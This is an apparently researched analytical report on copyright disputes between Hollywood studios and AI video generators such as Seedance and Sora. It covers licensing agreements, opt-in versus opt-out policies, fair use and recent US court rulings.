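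John Rogovin, ByteDance's general counsel, repeated that the company respects intellectual property rights. He spoke of "meaningful protections for rightsholders" and of strengthening safeguards across the company's AI services. This time he did not mention users, which made the agreement easier for both sides to announce because neither had to say who had been infringing.

### What the agreement left open

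In February the studios had asked for much more than a filter.

| What studios demanded in February | What the parties had announced by 17 August |
|---|---|
| Stop generating their characters | Guardrails, without details |
| Take their works out of the training data | No commitment |
| Identify the datasets used | No commitment |
| Account for past infringements | No commitment |
| End outside companies' access to the model | No commitment |

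ByteDance may have made some of these concessions in private. Knapp wrote that the parties did not readily share specifics, and The Next Web observed that outsiders cannot assess undisclosed guardrails and would not notice if ByteDance quietly loosened them.

According to The Next Web, the agreement addresses the complaint about what Seedance produces far more than the complaint about its training data. The parties have announced no inspection of the training data and no plan to retrain the model.

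Neither side announced a licence or a fee. The MOU's published wording concerns only protection, although Knapp described it as a framework for how the models "can pull from" existing films and series, which might suggest that the studios had agreed to let ByteDance use them. The wording includes nothing like the warrants that OpenAI had promised Disney in return for its characters.

ByteDance and the MPA named no outside auditor, no penalty and no deadline for the filter to meet a particular standard. If a new version of Seedance began producing SpongeBob again, the MPA could complain under the framework and publicise the failure. Its other options depend on terms the two organisations have not made public.

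The studios have not publicly given up their claims over the February clips. Only the studios, as owners, could do that or authorise the MPA to do it. US law generally gives copyright owners three years to sue, so the studios would have until early 2029 to sue over the first Seedance clips. The Next Web called the agreement "a truce, not a settlement", which fits what the parties disclosed.

Rights holders outside the MPA, such as independent animators and Japanese studios, are in an even weaker position because they are not part of its talks with ByteDance. The new filters may protect their characters too, but the parties have not said whether they have to. Japan had also opened its own inquiry into anime look-alikes made with Seedance, which an agreement with an American trade group cannot resolve.

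The studios still had good reasons to sign. A lawsuit against a Chinese company would have been slow and uncertain, and Seedance would have kept making clips in the meantime. Negotiation got them a better filter within months. ByteDance got public approval from the group that had told it to stop, while its newest models were available in American apps. Sunil (2026), in *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools*, listed the US version of TikTok among the services that already carried Seedance 2.5.

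### Film-makers as customers

ByteDance has since been selling Seedance to the film industry. On 22 October it offered 20 studios and directors worldwide a trial of Seedance 2.5 4K, which has four times as many pixels as the previous maximum of 1080p. EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026) did not name any of them, so the offer is not evidence that an MPA member has adopted the model. About 20 productions were also trying it, and a satellite television channel planned to broadcast one of them as early as November.

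In February, Netflix demanded that ByteDance end outside companies' access to Seedance 2.0, but on 16 November ByteDance opened the 4K version to outside developers. The filter in the newer model may address Netflix's concern, though developers now have wider access to Seedance than they did in February.

An admiring DoNews column the next day gave examples of professional use. Two popular Chinese television dramas had used Seedance for individual shots, including a seal in one and a mudslide in the other. The German director Tom Tykwer was using Seedance 2.5 to combine live actors with generated images. The column also said that leading Hollywood directors were using the model on set and in post-production, but the American director it quoted, Jon Erwin, was talking about AI tools in general. He said that without them his series *House of David* might never have started filming or provided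 600 jobs. His example complicates the argument that AI video only destroys film jobs, though he had a production to promote.

Professional customers need different safeguards from the ones ByteDance built for CapCut. A director who films an actor against a green screen has to upload a real face. A studio that wants a new shot of its own superhero needs the filter to allow that character only for its staff. ByteDance would have to check who owns the character and what the owner has allowed, and it has not publicly explained how.

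## Opt-out or opt-in: who must act first

OpenAI and ByteDance both eventually blocked famous characters such as SpongeBob, but neither conceded that the law required it. Copyright law gives some support to both opt-in and opt-out, though the case for opt-out is much weaker for the clips a tool produces than for the tool's training.

### Why owners say developers must ask

Copyright gives Paramount the exclusive right to copy SpongeBob, so anyone else needs its consent or a legal exception. This matters for a video generator only if its clips count as copies of the character. The U.S. Copyright Office, which registers copyrights and advises Congress, thinks they often do. Its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) noted that users had got near-exact film stills and protected characters out of AI tools, and concluded that such outputs "likely infringe". The Office's views do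 not bind courts, and it left to a later report the question of whether the developer or the user is liable.

Owners also argue that silence is not permission, and the Copyright Office agreed. It wrote that making owners opt out is "inconsistent with the basic principle that consent is required" for uses covered by their rights. AGORA's *Copyright Office Part 3 Generative AI Training Pre-Publication Version 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, reproduces the passage. The Office was discussing training, but the principle applies at least as well to clips, which show the public what the owner made. The Office added that if Congress ever created an exception for training, a right to opt out would at least leave owners some control.

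Courts have occasionally treated silence as consent. In 2006 a federal court in Nevada found that a writer named Blake Field had given Google an implied licence to show stored copies of his web pages, because he knew a simple tag would prevent it and chose not to use one. By contrast, Paramount had a few days' notice in October 2025 and an opt-out form that accepted one fictional character at a time, and a cartoonist who had never heard of Sora had made no choice.

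Google's book-scanning project shows both the strength and the limit of the consent argument. In 2011 a federal judge in New York rejected a settlement that would have let Google sell scanned books unless the copyright owners opted out, partly because copyright law does not expect owners to come forward to protect their rights. Four years later an appeals court held that scanning the books and showing short snippets was fair use, so Google had not needed permission for that part of the project, even if owners objected.

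The owners' remaining argument is that a developer can prevent infringement more cheaply than an owner can. This is a good reason for a policy, because the developer's system handles every request and every finished clip, while the owner sees only what people post. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing body, told the Copyright Office that "only those making copies know what they are copying". The argument is not a rule of law, though, since a company that copies a work directly is liable even if preventing the copying would have been expensive.

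In the studios' lawsuit against Midjourney, for example, they alleged that the prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man even though it didn't name him, according to *Disney and Universal sue Midjourney*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. They also said Midjourney could have used existing software to recognise copyrighted works. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* reported Midjourney's answer that it can't actively police tens of millions of users and relies on notices from owners. That is not a very good answer, because if checking the work of tens of millions of users is hard for the company that generates the images, it is harder for Disney, which has to search for them from outside.

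Owners know some things that developers don't, such as which characters they own, which versions have entered the public domain and what uses they would accept. Sora's filter blocked Dracula because it was built without this kind of information. It would probably take the least work for owners to supply lists and developers to do the blocking. A developer is therefore justified in asking Paramount for a list, but not in generating SpongeBob before the list arrives.

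### Fair use, parody and fan works

Supporters of opt-out can reply that some uses need nobody's permission. Under the Copyright Act, fair use "is not an infringement of copyright". If a clip is fair use, it doesn't infringe Paramount's copyright, whether Paramount has said nothing or refused permission.

A strict opt-in policy would block unlicensed uses even when they are fair use, and parody is the clearest example. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that even a commercial parody, a rap version of Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman", could be fair use. A parody has to copy enough of the original for people to recognise it, and owners seldom license parodies of their own work. The Sora clip in which SpongeBob cooks something like crystal meth might qualify as a parody of a wholesome children's show. The clips of him fleeing a traffic stop are harder to defend, because they arguably use him to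 make fun of police footage, and the Court said that borrowing a work to mock something else needs more justification. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues more broadly that copyright lawsuits against AI developers threaten creative expression.

Fair use is nonetheless an awkward basis for a policy that covers every character. The defendant has to prove it, and courts decide it one use at a time. A developer that receives the request "SpongeBob at the beach" can't tell whether the result will be a parody or just a new cartoon. The Supreme Court also made the defence harder in 2023, in a case about Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince. If a commercial use has much the same purpose as the original, the first fair use factor will probably weigh against fair use unless the copier has some other justification. *OpenAI’s “Sora” Sparks Copyright and Fair Use Debate* applied this to Sora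 and concluded that a recreated film that tells a story and entertains could be considered to have the same purpose as the original film.

Opt-out also protects parody poorly. Once Paramount objects, the tool blocks every request for SpongeBob, including lawful ones, and the owners who most dislike mockery are likely to object first. To protect parody, a developer would have to allow it against the owner's wishes and defend the clips in court. Neither OpenAI nor ByteDance has proposed this. For parody, whether owners have a veto matters more than whether the policy is opt-out or opt-in.

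Fan works come closer to supporting opt-out. A fan who draws SpongeBob and posts the picture rarely asks first. Many such pictures may infringe, but owners usually complain only about the ones they mind. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told the Copyright Office that an opt-out system would create "a default of permissiveness" and a more open creative environment. Altman made a similar appeal when he called Sora's clips "interactive fan fiction". But an owner who tolerates a fan's drawing has not agreed to let a company supply SpongeBob clips to millions of users, which involves far more money.

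### Owners nobody can find

An opt-in policy works badly when there is nobody to ask. A studio may have dissolved decades ago, or an illustrator may have died without known heirs. The work then stays unavailable even if no living person would object to its use.

An opt-in rule poses a serious problem for training. TechNet, a technology industry group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that developers need tens of billions of works to train an effective model. The Office accepted that the growing market for licences does not prove that developers can license everything they need. It discussed extended collective licensing as a possible remedy, in which a body that represents many owners of one type of work, such as illustrations, negotiates a licence for all works of that type. Owners who dislike the terms can withdraw and negotiate for themselves.

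Extended collective licensing includes an opt-out, but it treats owners who do not opt out much better than OpenAI's launch policy did, because a representative body negotiates a price for them, under government supervision, before anyone uses their work. Several groups representing visual artists told the Office that such licensing might suit them. The MPA opposed it, warning that it could tip the market in favour of those who exploit owners' works. The Office recommended leaving the licensing market alone for now and considering such schemes only where the market fails for particular types of work.

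The difficulty of finding owners hardly affects the dispute over famous characters. OpenAI knew who owned them, since it contacted studios before the launch. Users also lose little if the tool doesn't draw a forgotten character, because it can draw a new one.

### What notice-and-takedown covers

OpenAI could point out that American owners already have to object to infringing videos on other websites. In 1998 Congress added section 512 to the Copyright Act, which shields online services from damages for certain infringements by their users. For a video site such as YouTube, the procedure works like this:

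1. A user uploads a clip.
2. The owner sends the site a notice that identifies the copyrighted work, says where the clip is, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
3. The site promptly removes the clip and tells the user.
4. The user may send a counter-notice if they think the removal was a mistake. The site then restores the clip within 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner sues.

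The site doesn't have to search for infringement, but it must close the accounts of repeat infringers. It can lose its protection if it knows of a specific infringing clip and leaves it up, or if it profits directly from infringement it has the right and ability to control.

This is the best American precedent for making owners act first, but its protection for hosting covers infringement that occurs "by reason of the storage at the direction of a user". YouTube users upload finished videos for the site to store, whereas a Sora user can type "SpongeBob cooking" and OpenAI's model makes the video. If making the video infringes Paramount's copyright, the infringement happens before there is a file to store.

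OpenAI would have a better argument for a clip that a user chose to post in Sora's feed. A court might accept that OpenAI was storing the clip at the user's direction, but this would not necessarily excuse generating it. OpenAI would also have to satisfy the rule about profit and control, and a company whose model generates every frame has more control over the result than an ordinary video site. Section 512 still applies in the usual way when someone posts a Sora or Seedance clip on YouTube. Paramount can ask YouTube to remove it, and YouTube keeps its protection if it complies.

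Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* compares generators with Sony's Betamax video recorder, which also frightened Hollywood. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that selling a copying device did not by itself make Sony responsible for its customers' infringement. But a Betamax only recorded television broadcasts, whereas a generator can itself supply Darth Vader's appearance. On this point, the Copyright Office quoted the line "a model is not a magical portal" from two scholars, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann.

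### Europe's opt-out covers training

European Union copyright law has an opt-out rule. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, which means using software to analyse large amounts of material for patterns. This permission does not apply if the owner has expressly reserved the right, for example through a machine-readable notice on a website. A separate rule lets research organisations and museums mine works for scientific research even if the owner objects.

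To the extent that AI training counts as mining, rights holders in Europe who stay silent do permit it, so a developer there has an argument that OpenAI lacks in the United States. But the directive allows developers to copy works for analysis, and doesn't give them a right to show the public new films about the characters. If Paramount forgot to reserve its rights and a company lawfully trained a model on SpongeBob, the company would still need Paramount's permission, or another exception such as the one for parody, to distribute a clip of him.

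Even for training, owners have found opt-outs hard to use. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that websites could easily keep out its data-collecting software with robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors. Paramount can put that file on its own site, but not on a fan's site full of SpongeBob pictures. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, complained that blocking AI developers this way could also remove a site from search results. Opting out after training also doesn't remove the work from the finished model. Opting out of clips is easier in this respect, because a developer can add a filter at any time.

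### What the courts have decided so far

American courts have ruled several times on AI training, with mixed results, and have said less about generated clips. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarised two 2025 decisions about language models. In a case against Anthropic, the judge found that training was fair use but that building a general library from pirated books was not. In a case against Meta, the judge thought training would usually not be fair use, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had argued their case poorly.

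The first appeals court to rule on AI training sided with the copyright owner. ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, had used Thomson Reuters's summaries of court decisions to train a competing search tool. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), decided on 29 September 2026, the court called this "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and held that the use was not fair. ROSS argued that it never showed the summaries to customers. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court looked at the purpose of the training and found that both companies used the summaries to help people find relevant law. The court also wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

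The studios will like that sentence, since asking every owner for permission is mostly an inconvenience. But ROSS's tool only returned passages from existing court opinions, while a video generator makes new pictures and has many uses that don't compete with any film. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported that the court stressed that the case was not about generative AI, though lawyers expected others to test its reasoning almost immediately. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) called the decision a disservice to fair use. In New York, OpenAI and other defendants have asked a judge to rule on training without a trial. Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief against them that October, arguing that developers can already buy licences for training and that unlicensed copying harms that market.

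For clips, the most relevant decision is in the studios' case against MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge refused to dismiss the case. The complaint identified dozens of characters distinctive enough for copyright to protect separately from their films, and its sample images made it plausible that Hailuo "readily produces infringing images when prompted". The judge also found enough initial basis for an American court to hear the case, because MiniMax had applied for a US trademark. The judge was ruling on the studios' allegations, which they still have to prove.

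The studios also accused MiniMax of advertising Hailuo with their characters. This matters because the Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling in *Cox v. Sony* requires intent for contributory infringement. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *How courts are starting to apply Cox* explains that a copyright owner can show intent only by proving that the company actively induced infringement or that its service has no substantial lawful use. Video generators plainly have lawful uses, so owners must prove inducement, and the MiniMax judge thought the advertisements could amount to it. News publishers did worse against Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies news plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reported that the judge wouldn't let The New York Times and the Daily News add new contributory claims.

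*Cox* weakens an owner's objection under an opt-out policy. Before the ruling, a notice could help show that a company knew about its users' infringement and kept serving them. That knowledge is no longer enough for contributory liability, so a developer could ignore many objections without incurring it if courts decide that users make the clips. The developer may be liable even without an objection if courts decide that it makes the clips itself.

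### The case against Midjourney

No court has yet decided that question in the Midjourney case. In its July motion based on *Cox*, Midjourney argued that the studios had not alleged that it encouraged anyone to infringe, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026). The studios replied that their complaints contained plenty of evidence of intent and that Midjourney had ignored their vicarious liability claim, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). PayAuthors reported that the motion was still pending in mid-October. Even if Midjourney wins it, the studios can still pursue their claim that Midjourney itself infringes.

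Midjourney has also tried to use the studios' own interest in AI to support its fair use defence. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, describes a 15 June ruling that mostly went against Midjourney. The judge said the studios' use of AI does not show that Midjourney's copying was transformative, and that courts consistently reject "everybody else is doing it" as a defence. OpenAI defended its opt-out policy partly by saying it had to keep up with competitors doing the same, so the judge's remark also weakens that argument.

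The same ruling lets the studios keep secret the prompts they tried but left out of their complaints. Tushnet, a law professor, thinks this was a mistake, because those prompts would help show how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. If Disney needed only one attempt to get Darth Vader, Midjourney's safeguards were poor, but if it needed a thousand, they may have been quite good. The judge considered the undisclosed prompts trivial compared with the tens of millions of subscriber prompts connected with the studios' works, which the two sides plan to sample.

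A win for Midjourney on training would not entitle OpenAI or ByteDance to show SpongeBob and stop only when Paramount complained. Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, a law firm note, points out that recognisable pictures could still create separate liability.

### An illustrative example: 500 characters and 20 generators

Suppose an owner has 500 characters and the market has 20 video generators, each with an opt-out policy that, like Sora's at its launch, accepts objections to one character at a time. The owner would have to file 10,000 objections to keep all its characters out. At ten minutes each, that would take one person about 1,667 hours, or nearly 42 weeks of full-time work. Each new generator would add 500 objections, and each new character would add 20.

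These numbers are invented, and the total depends heavily on how owners must object. If each developer accepted one objection for a whole catalogue, the owner would send 20 letters. If all 20 developers shared a register, the owner would file one list. Much of the burden therefore came from OpenAI's refusal to accept blanket requests. OpenAI could have accepted them and kept its opt-out policy. But a simpler process would not help with clips made before the owner objected.

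Under an opt-in policy, the owner files nothing unless it wants its characters in a tool. It then negotiates at most 20 licences, each covering as many characters as the owner likes. Disney included more than 200 characters in its agreement with OpenAI.

Developers have more to do under opt-in than under opt-out, but less than they might claim. They need a filter under either policy, because they can't honour an owner's objection without one. Under opt-in, the filter must also recognise characters that nobody has listed. If 1,000 owners had 500 characters each, every developer's filter would have to recognise 500,000, and it would sometimes block harmless videos, such as one of an ordinary yellow sponge.

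| Who | Under opt-out, one character per form | Under opt-in |
|---|---|---|
| Owner of 500 characters | 10,000 objections | No objections; up to 20 licences if it wants them |
| Cartoonist with one character | 20 objections, if they hear about all 20 tools | No objections, but filters may miss the character |
| Each developer | Blocks the characters that owners list | Blocks unlisted characters too, and negotiates licences |

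The cartoonist has to discover that the tools exist before opting out, which is a bigger problem than the roughly three hours it takes to fill out twenty forms. OpenAI told large studios and talent agencies about its policy rather than individual artists. The Recording Academy told the Copyright Office that opt-outs widen the gap between "the haves and the have-nots". SAG-AFTRA's complaint that opting out isn't informed consent applies especially well to artists who were never told about the policy.

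Opt-in gives a cartoonist a better right than opt-out, but it may not protect them much, because a filter for famous characters may still miss theirs. Suing is also harder for a cartoonist than for a studio. American copyright owners normally have to register a work before they can sue, and they can generally claim the range of damages set by law only if they registered before the infringement began.

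A cartoonist who wants publicity might prefer opt-out because it makes the character available without a negotiation. Under opt-in, a developer with 20 employees working on licences would probably call Disney before the cartoonist. A simple opt-in form would solve most of this problem without taking control away from any owner.

### A ban, a licence and an opt-in policy

A tool may refuse to draw SpongeBob under different rules, though people often describe any such tool as opt-in. OpenAI's rule for software developers was a ban, because it gave owners no way to agree. The planned Disney licence allowed particular characters on particular terms. A developer could license 200 characters from Disney and keep an opt-out policy for characters owned by anyone else.

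Under an opt-in policy, the tool refuses requests to use an owner's material unless that owner has allowed it.

| Request | Ban on all known characters | Licence for listed characters | Opt-in policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A famous character whose owner has said nothing | Refused | Depends on the rule for unlisted characters | Refused |
| A character whose owner has agreed | Refused | Allowed within the licence, if listed | Allowed on the owner's terms |
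| An obscure character whose owner has said nothing | Allowed if the developer doesn't know it | Depends on the rule for unlisted characters | Forbidden, though a filter may miss it |
| A lawful parody of a famous character | Refused | Depends on the licence or the rule for unlisted characters | Refused unless the owner agrees or the policy makes an exception |

A ban on known characters has the same effect for Paramount as an opt-in policy until the company wants to sell a SpongeBob licence. The two policies differ from the start for a cartoonist whose characters are unknown, because the ban might not protect them.

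## Why Seedance 2.0 drew the stronger reaction

The MPA and its members reacted faster to Seedance 2.0 than to Sora 2, used harsher language, and sent more letters. There are five main explanations: ByteDance had weaker safeguards at launch, Seedance's clips were more convincing, Seedance came second, Disney had made a deal with OpenAI between the two launches, and ByteDance is Chinese. Several could be true at once, but they lead to different predictions.

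| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Weaker safeguards at launch | Studios respond most strongly to the tool that blocks least, and relent when its filters improve |
| More convincing clips | Better tools draw stronger responses, whoever makes them |
| Coming second | Studios lose patience with each new release and stop trusting promises |
| Disney's tie to OpenAI | Disney goes easy on OpenAI, while studios without a tie treat both companies alike |
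| ByteDance is Chinese | Studios treat Chinese developers more harshly than American ones that do the same thing |

Sora and Seedance differed in most of these ways at once, so comparing the two can't show which differences explain the stronger reaction to Seedance. The studios' disputes with three other developers help to separate the possible causes.

### Midjourney, MiniMax and Google

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, an American company, on 11 June 2025, more than three months before Sora 2 came out. IPWatchdog's *Disney and Universal Become Latest to Sue Midjourney Over Generative AI Service* (2025) reported that the studios called the service a "bottomless pit of plagiarism" and described infringement as a "feature" of it. The MPA made the same charge against Seedance eight months later. The studios also compared Midjourney's service to a "virtual vending machine" in the complaint,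 which is reproduced in *Midjourney Lawsuit* (2025). At the time, Midjourney made only still images and was preparing to add video.

On 16 September 2025 the same two studios and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax, the Shanghai company behind the video generator Hailuo. David Singer, who later wrote Disney's letter to ByteDance, signed the complaint, *Disney v. Minimax* (2025). The studios had written to MiniMax on 27 August, listing dozens of characters from Bart Simpson to Shrek. They said MiniMax gave no substantive reply and kept generating the characters. They reused the vending machine comparison, and their legal claims were much the same as those against Midjourney. In both cases the studios argued that the company was liable even if its subscribers did the copying, a point the European Audiovisual Observatory noted about the Midjourney case.

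Disney wrote to Google on 10 December 2025. Singer accused Google of infringement on a "massive scale", a phrase Charles Rivkin of the MPA used about Seedance two months later. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reported Disney's claims that Google had refused to adopt any technical safeguards and that Disney had raised the problem for months. Robert Iger, Disney's chief executive, confirmed that the companies had been talking for months, according to 9to5Google.

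Google removed the videos Disney had flagged and spoke of a "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship", according to HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist*. Two days after Disney's cease-and-desist letter, Google's image tool Nano Banana stopped generating images of Disney characters, according to the Substack essay *Seedance 2.0 and the New AI Hollywood Playbook*.

| Developer | Country | How it answered complaints | Strongest known step against it |
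|---|---|---|---|
| Midjourney | United States | Contests the claims in court | Lawsuit |
| MiniMax | China | No substantive reply, according to the studios | Lawsuit |
| OpenAI | United States | Promised owners more control and added filters within days | Letter from Disney |
| Google | United States | Removed flagged videos and blocked characters | Letter from Disney |
| ByteDance | China | Promised safeguards within days and delayed its wider release | Letters from five studios and the MPA |

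A lawsuit is a stronger step than a letter because a court can award damages and order a company to stop. The studios asked for both in their lawsuit against MiniMax. They also went further against an American image generator than against ByteDance, since no studio is known to have sued over Seedance.

The studios have sued one American company and one Chinese company, and have only sent letters to two other American companies and another Chinese company. How a company responded to complaints seems to have mattered more than where it was based. But five cases are too few to establish a rule, and studios also consider what a lawsuit would cost and whether they would win.

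### Safeguards at launch

Rivkin gave this explanation when he wrote that Seedance lacked "meaningful safeguards". If he was right, Seedance should have let more requests through in its first days than Sora did in its own. Nobody appears to have published a test that gave both tools the same requests. The available evidence doesn't suggest much difference for characters, since OpenAI at first deliberately let Sora generate them.

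Seedance 2.0 does seem to have had weaker protections for real people than Sora 2. OpenAI at least had a rule against generating living public figures from text, while ByteDance's launch rule covered only uploaded portraits. The clip that set off the MPA's statement showed two actors. Weak protection for faces helps explain why the reaction began so quickly and why actors joined it, but it explains less about the studios' complaints over Superman and SpongeBob.

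The studios may also have expected more of developers by February. Their complaint against MiniMax said that rival services already screened both requests and finished images. It also argued that MiniMax could have blocked Darth Vader, since its Hailuo service already refused requests for nudity and violence. OpenAI and Google then tightened their own filters. ByteDance therefore had less excuse for leaving characters unprotected in February than OpenAI had in October, even if Seedance 2.0 and Sora 2 blocked about the same amount.

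The MPA's later conduct fits this explanation well. It praised ByteDance in August, after the filters had improved.

### More convincing clips

No Film School's *MPA Calls out Seedance 2.0 for Its Unauthorized Use of Copyrighted Works* (2026) described the infringement in Seedance's clips as "on another level" from that in clips made with Sora or Kling, the video generator from the Chinese company Kuaishou. Asia Society's commentary *Cinematic Sovereignty* (2026) called Seedance's clips a leap ahead of those from every other video model. Paramount told ByteDance that Seedance's output was "often indistinguishable, both visually and audibly" from the studio's characters, according to *ByteDance backpedals after Seedance 2.0 turned Hollywood icons into AI “clip art”*. Infringement is easier to prove in court from a close copy than from a vague resemblance, and a close copy is also a better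 substitute for the original.

Seedance's low price added to the alarm. In their March letter, Senators Marsha Blackburn and Peter Welch cited a creator who claimed that Seedance had reproduced the most expensive shot in the racing film *F1* for nine cents. The claim shows why a studio would worry about copying, but not that anyone could have made the film that cheaply, because it concerns copying a shot that others had already invented and filmed.

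Voters on Arena also preferred Seedance's clips to Sora's, so the difference in quality was probably real. But it doesn't explain the studios' legal decisions very well, because they had already sued over much less capable tools than Seedance. They sued Midjourney over still pictures, and MiniMax when Hailuo's clips lasted ten seconds at most. In the MiniMax complaint, they wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before Hailuo could make unauthorised videos as long as a film.

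Seedance 2.5 is also hard to reconcile with the idea that quality drove the studios' response. ByteDance launched this more capable model 17 days before the MPA announced its agreement with ByteDance. If quality were the cause, the studios should have been angrier in August than in February.

Better clips more plausibly explain how quickly Hollywood reacted. People share videos that look like real films, so the MPA didn't need to search for examples.

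### Coming second

Warner Bros. Discovery held this view, complaining in February about infringing first and adding safeguards later. The Substack essay on Hollywood's new playbook makes the same case at greater length, arguing that by 2026 any developer could have listed the most famous characters and blocked them before launch. Google's two-day turnaround suggests that blocking them is not very hard. The essay acknowledges that it has no proof that companies deliberately delay safeguards.

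The studios' responses to the two companies' promises are better evidence that they had lost patience. No wave of letters followed Altman's promise in October, but Warner, Netflix, Sony and the MPA all wrote to ByteDance after it had promised stronger safeguards. They had heard this kind of promise before, but OpenAI had also given them more reason to wait, because it described its plans and added filters the same day.

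Growing impatience alone doesn't explain the stronger reaction to Seedance 2.0. The studios had already sued Midjourney in June and MiniMax two weeks before Sora 2 came out. If they had been getting less patient with each release, they would have treated OpenAI more harshly than MiniMax.

Prior contact may explain why Seedance 2.0 drew the stronger reaction. OpenAI had dealt with the studios before it launched Sora 2, and Disney spent months talking to Google before it sent a letter. Studios seem to complain privately first to companies they already deal with. There is no report that ByteDance warned any studio about Seedance 2.0, so the studios may have had less reason to hold back in public.

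### Disney's tie to OpenAI

Singer wrote to Google on Disney's behalf one day before Disney announced that it had licensed characters including Mickey Mouse to OpenAI. *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, called the licence "a carrot in a carrot-and-stick strategy", with letters and lawsuits as the stick.

By February 2026 Disney also had a licensing deal with OpenAI to protect. OpenAI had accepted limits on which characters Sora would offer, and it would have had less reason to do so if people could get Darth Vader from Seedance without limits. The Decoder described the deal as exclusive, which would have made unlicensed competition a bigger problem. The studios had made a similar argument in the MiniMax complaint, that unlicensed generators undercut companies that negotiate for permission and keep to the terms. But they made it three months before the OpenAI deal,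 so Disney didn't need that deal to object to Seedance.

The main problem with this explanation is that Disney had no licence with OpenAI in October 2025, when the MPA issued its milder statement about Sora 2. Disney had just accused OpenAI of infringement in a letter, which suggests it wasn't trying to keep relations friendly, even if the two companies were already negotiating.

Disney's interest in OpenAI may have affected how quickly it wrote to ByteDance, but can't explain most of the campaign. Paramount, Warner, Netflix and Sony had no part in the licence, yet all four sent letters within a week of Disney's.

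The partnership collapsed in March 2026, before the MPA and ByteDance reached their agreement in August. Disney then had one less reason to oppose Seedance, but ByteDance had also improved its filters by the time of the agreement, so either change could have softened the tone.

### ByteDance as a Chinese company

Rivkin called Seedance a "Chinese AI service" in February, and the studios had used much the same words for Hailuo in the first paragraph of their complaint. Axios went further in its report on the MPA's letter, saying in its own voice, without giving evidence, that Chinese models have "less regard" for American owners' rights.

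The senators strongly emphasized ByteDance's Chinese nationality. In a letter dated 17 March, released by the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, they told ByteDance to shut Seedance down immediately and remove unlicensed works from its data. They cited China's "long record of copyright abuses" and its place on the US government's Priority Watch List, which names countries with serious intellectual property problems. They said ByteDance had to close Seedance if it wanted to build lasting economic ties with "democratic, free market economies".

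Some of the senators' criticism was weaker than it sounded. They wrote that "ByteDance and the Chinese government are unwilling to comply with our laws", but the passages Blackburn's office published contain no evidence that the government had a role in the launch. They also objected to ByteDance bringing Seedance 2.0 into American markets, though its reported American release was still about three weeks away. They described ByteDance as part of "a larger trend" of AI companies taking protected work, which suggests that nationality wasn't their only concern. ByteDance was already a target in Washington, where Congress had passed a law in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok's American business.

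Asia Society's commentary gives a broader political reason to treat Seedance differently. It argues that Hollywood has spread American values and tastes for a century, and that the United States will lose some of that influence if film-makers around the world come to depend on Chinese tools. A politician who accepts this argument could worry more about Seedance than Sora even if both infringed equally.

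The same commentary undercuts the idea that Chinese developers behave worse by listing OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI among the companies whose tools allowed copyrighted characters at launch. It also says that weak enforcement in China may make films easier to collect for training, but that this doesn't establish what any particular model was trained on.

Nationality does not seem to have decided the studios' response. They sued Midjourney, an American company, before they sued MiniMax, a Chinese one, and their language was at least as harsh. They also appealed to patriotism against Midjourney, writing in the complaint about "American creative innovation". The MPA's cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance was its first to a major AI company, so it had not sent one to Kuaishou, a Chinese company that released Kling 3.0 at around the same time as Seedance 2.0.

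ByteDance's nationality explains the language of the reaction and Congress's interest better than it explains the studios' legal steps. The parts of the studios' letters to ByteDance that reached the press were mostly about characters, training and safeguards.

### Japan's complaints about both tools

Japan's government complained about both Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0. Its responses are useful to compare because it had no stake in Disney's licence and Japanese companies own many of the characters that users copied. By mid-October 2025, Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for intellectual property, had formally asked OpenAI to prevent infringement, according to The Express Tribune's *Japanese government urges OpenAI to prevent copyright violations in Sora 2* (2025). Users had made clips that closely resembled *Dragon Ball*, *Bleach* and *Spirited Away*.

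Japan had limited power to enforce the request. heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos* reported that the government had no legal basis for it. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* noted that some politicians had pointed to Article 16 of the country's new AI Promotion Act, which allows the government to investigate AI systems. These accounts are compatible because a government can have the power to investigate a company without being able to make it stop.

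Japan's government responded to Seedance 2.0 one day after its official launch. Kimi Onoda, by then the minister responsible for intellectual property, said that unauthorised use of copyrighted material "cannot be overlooked", according to Adnkronos' *Japan Minister Onoda Raps ByteDance’s New AI Video Model* (2026). Kwaak's *ByteDance faces Japan scrutiny over AI clips using copyrighted characters* (2026) reported that the government had directed ByteDance to act on illegal content on its platforms. According to the OECD's *Seedance 2.0 AI Video Generator Causes Copyright Infringement Concerns and Investigation* (2026), a partly machine-written record of the incident, Japan also opened an investigation.

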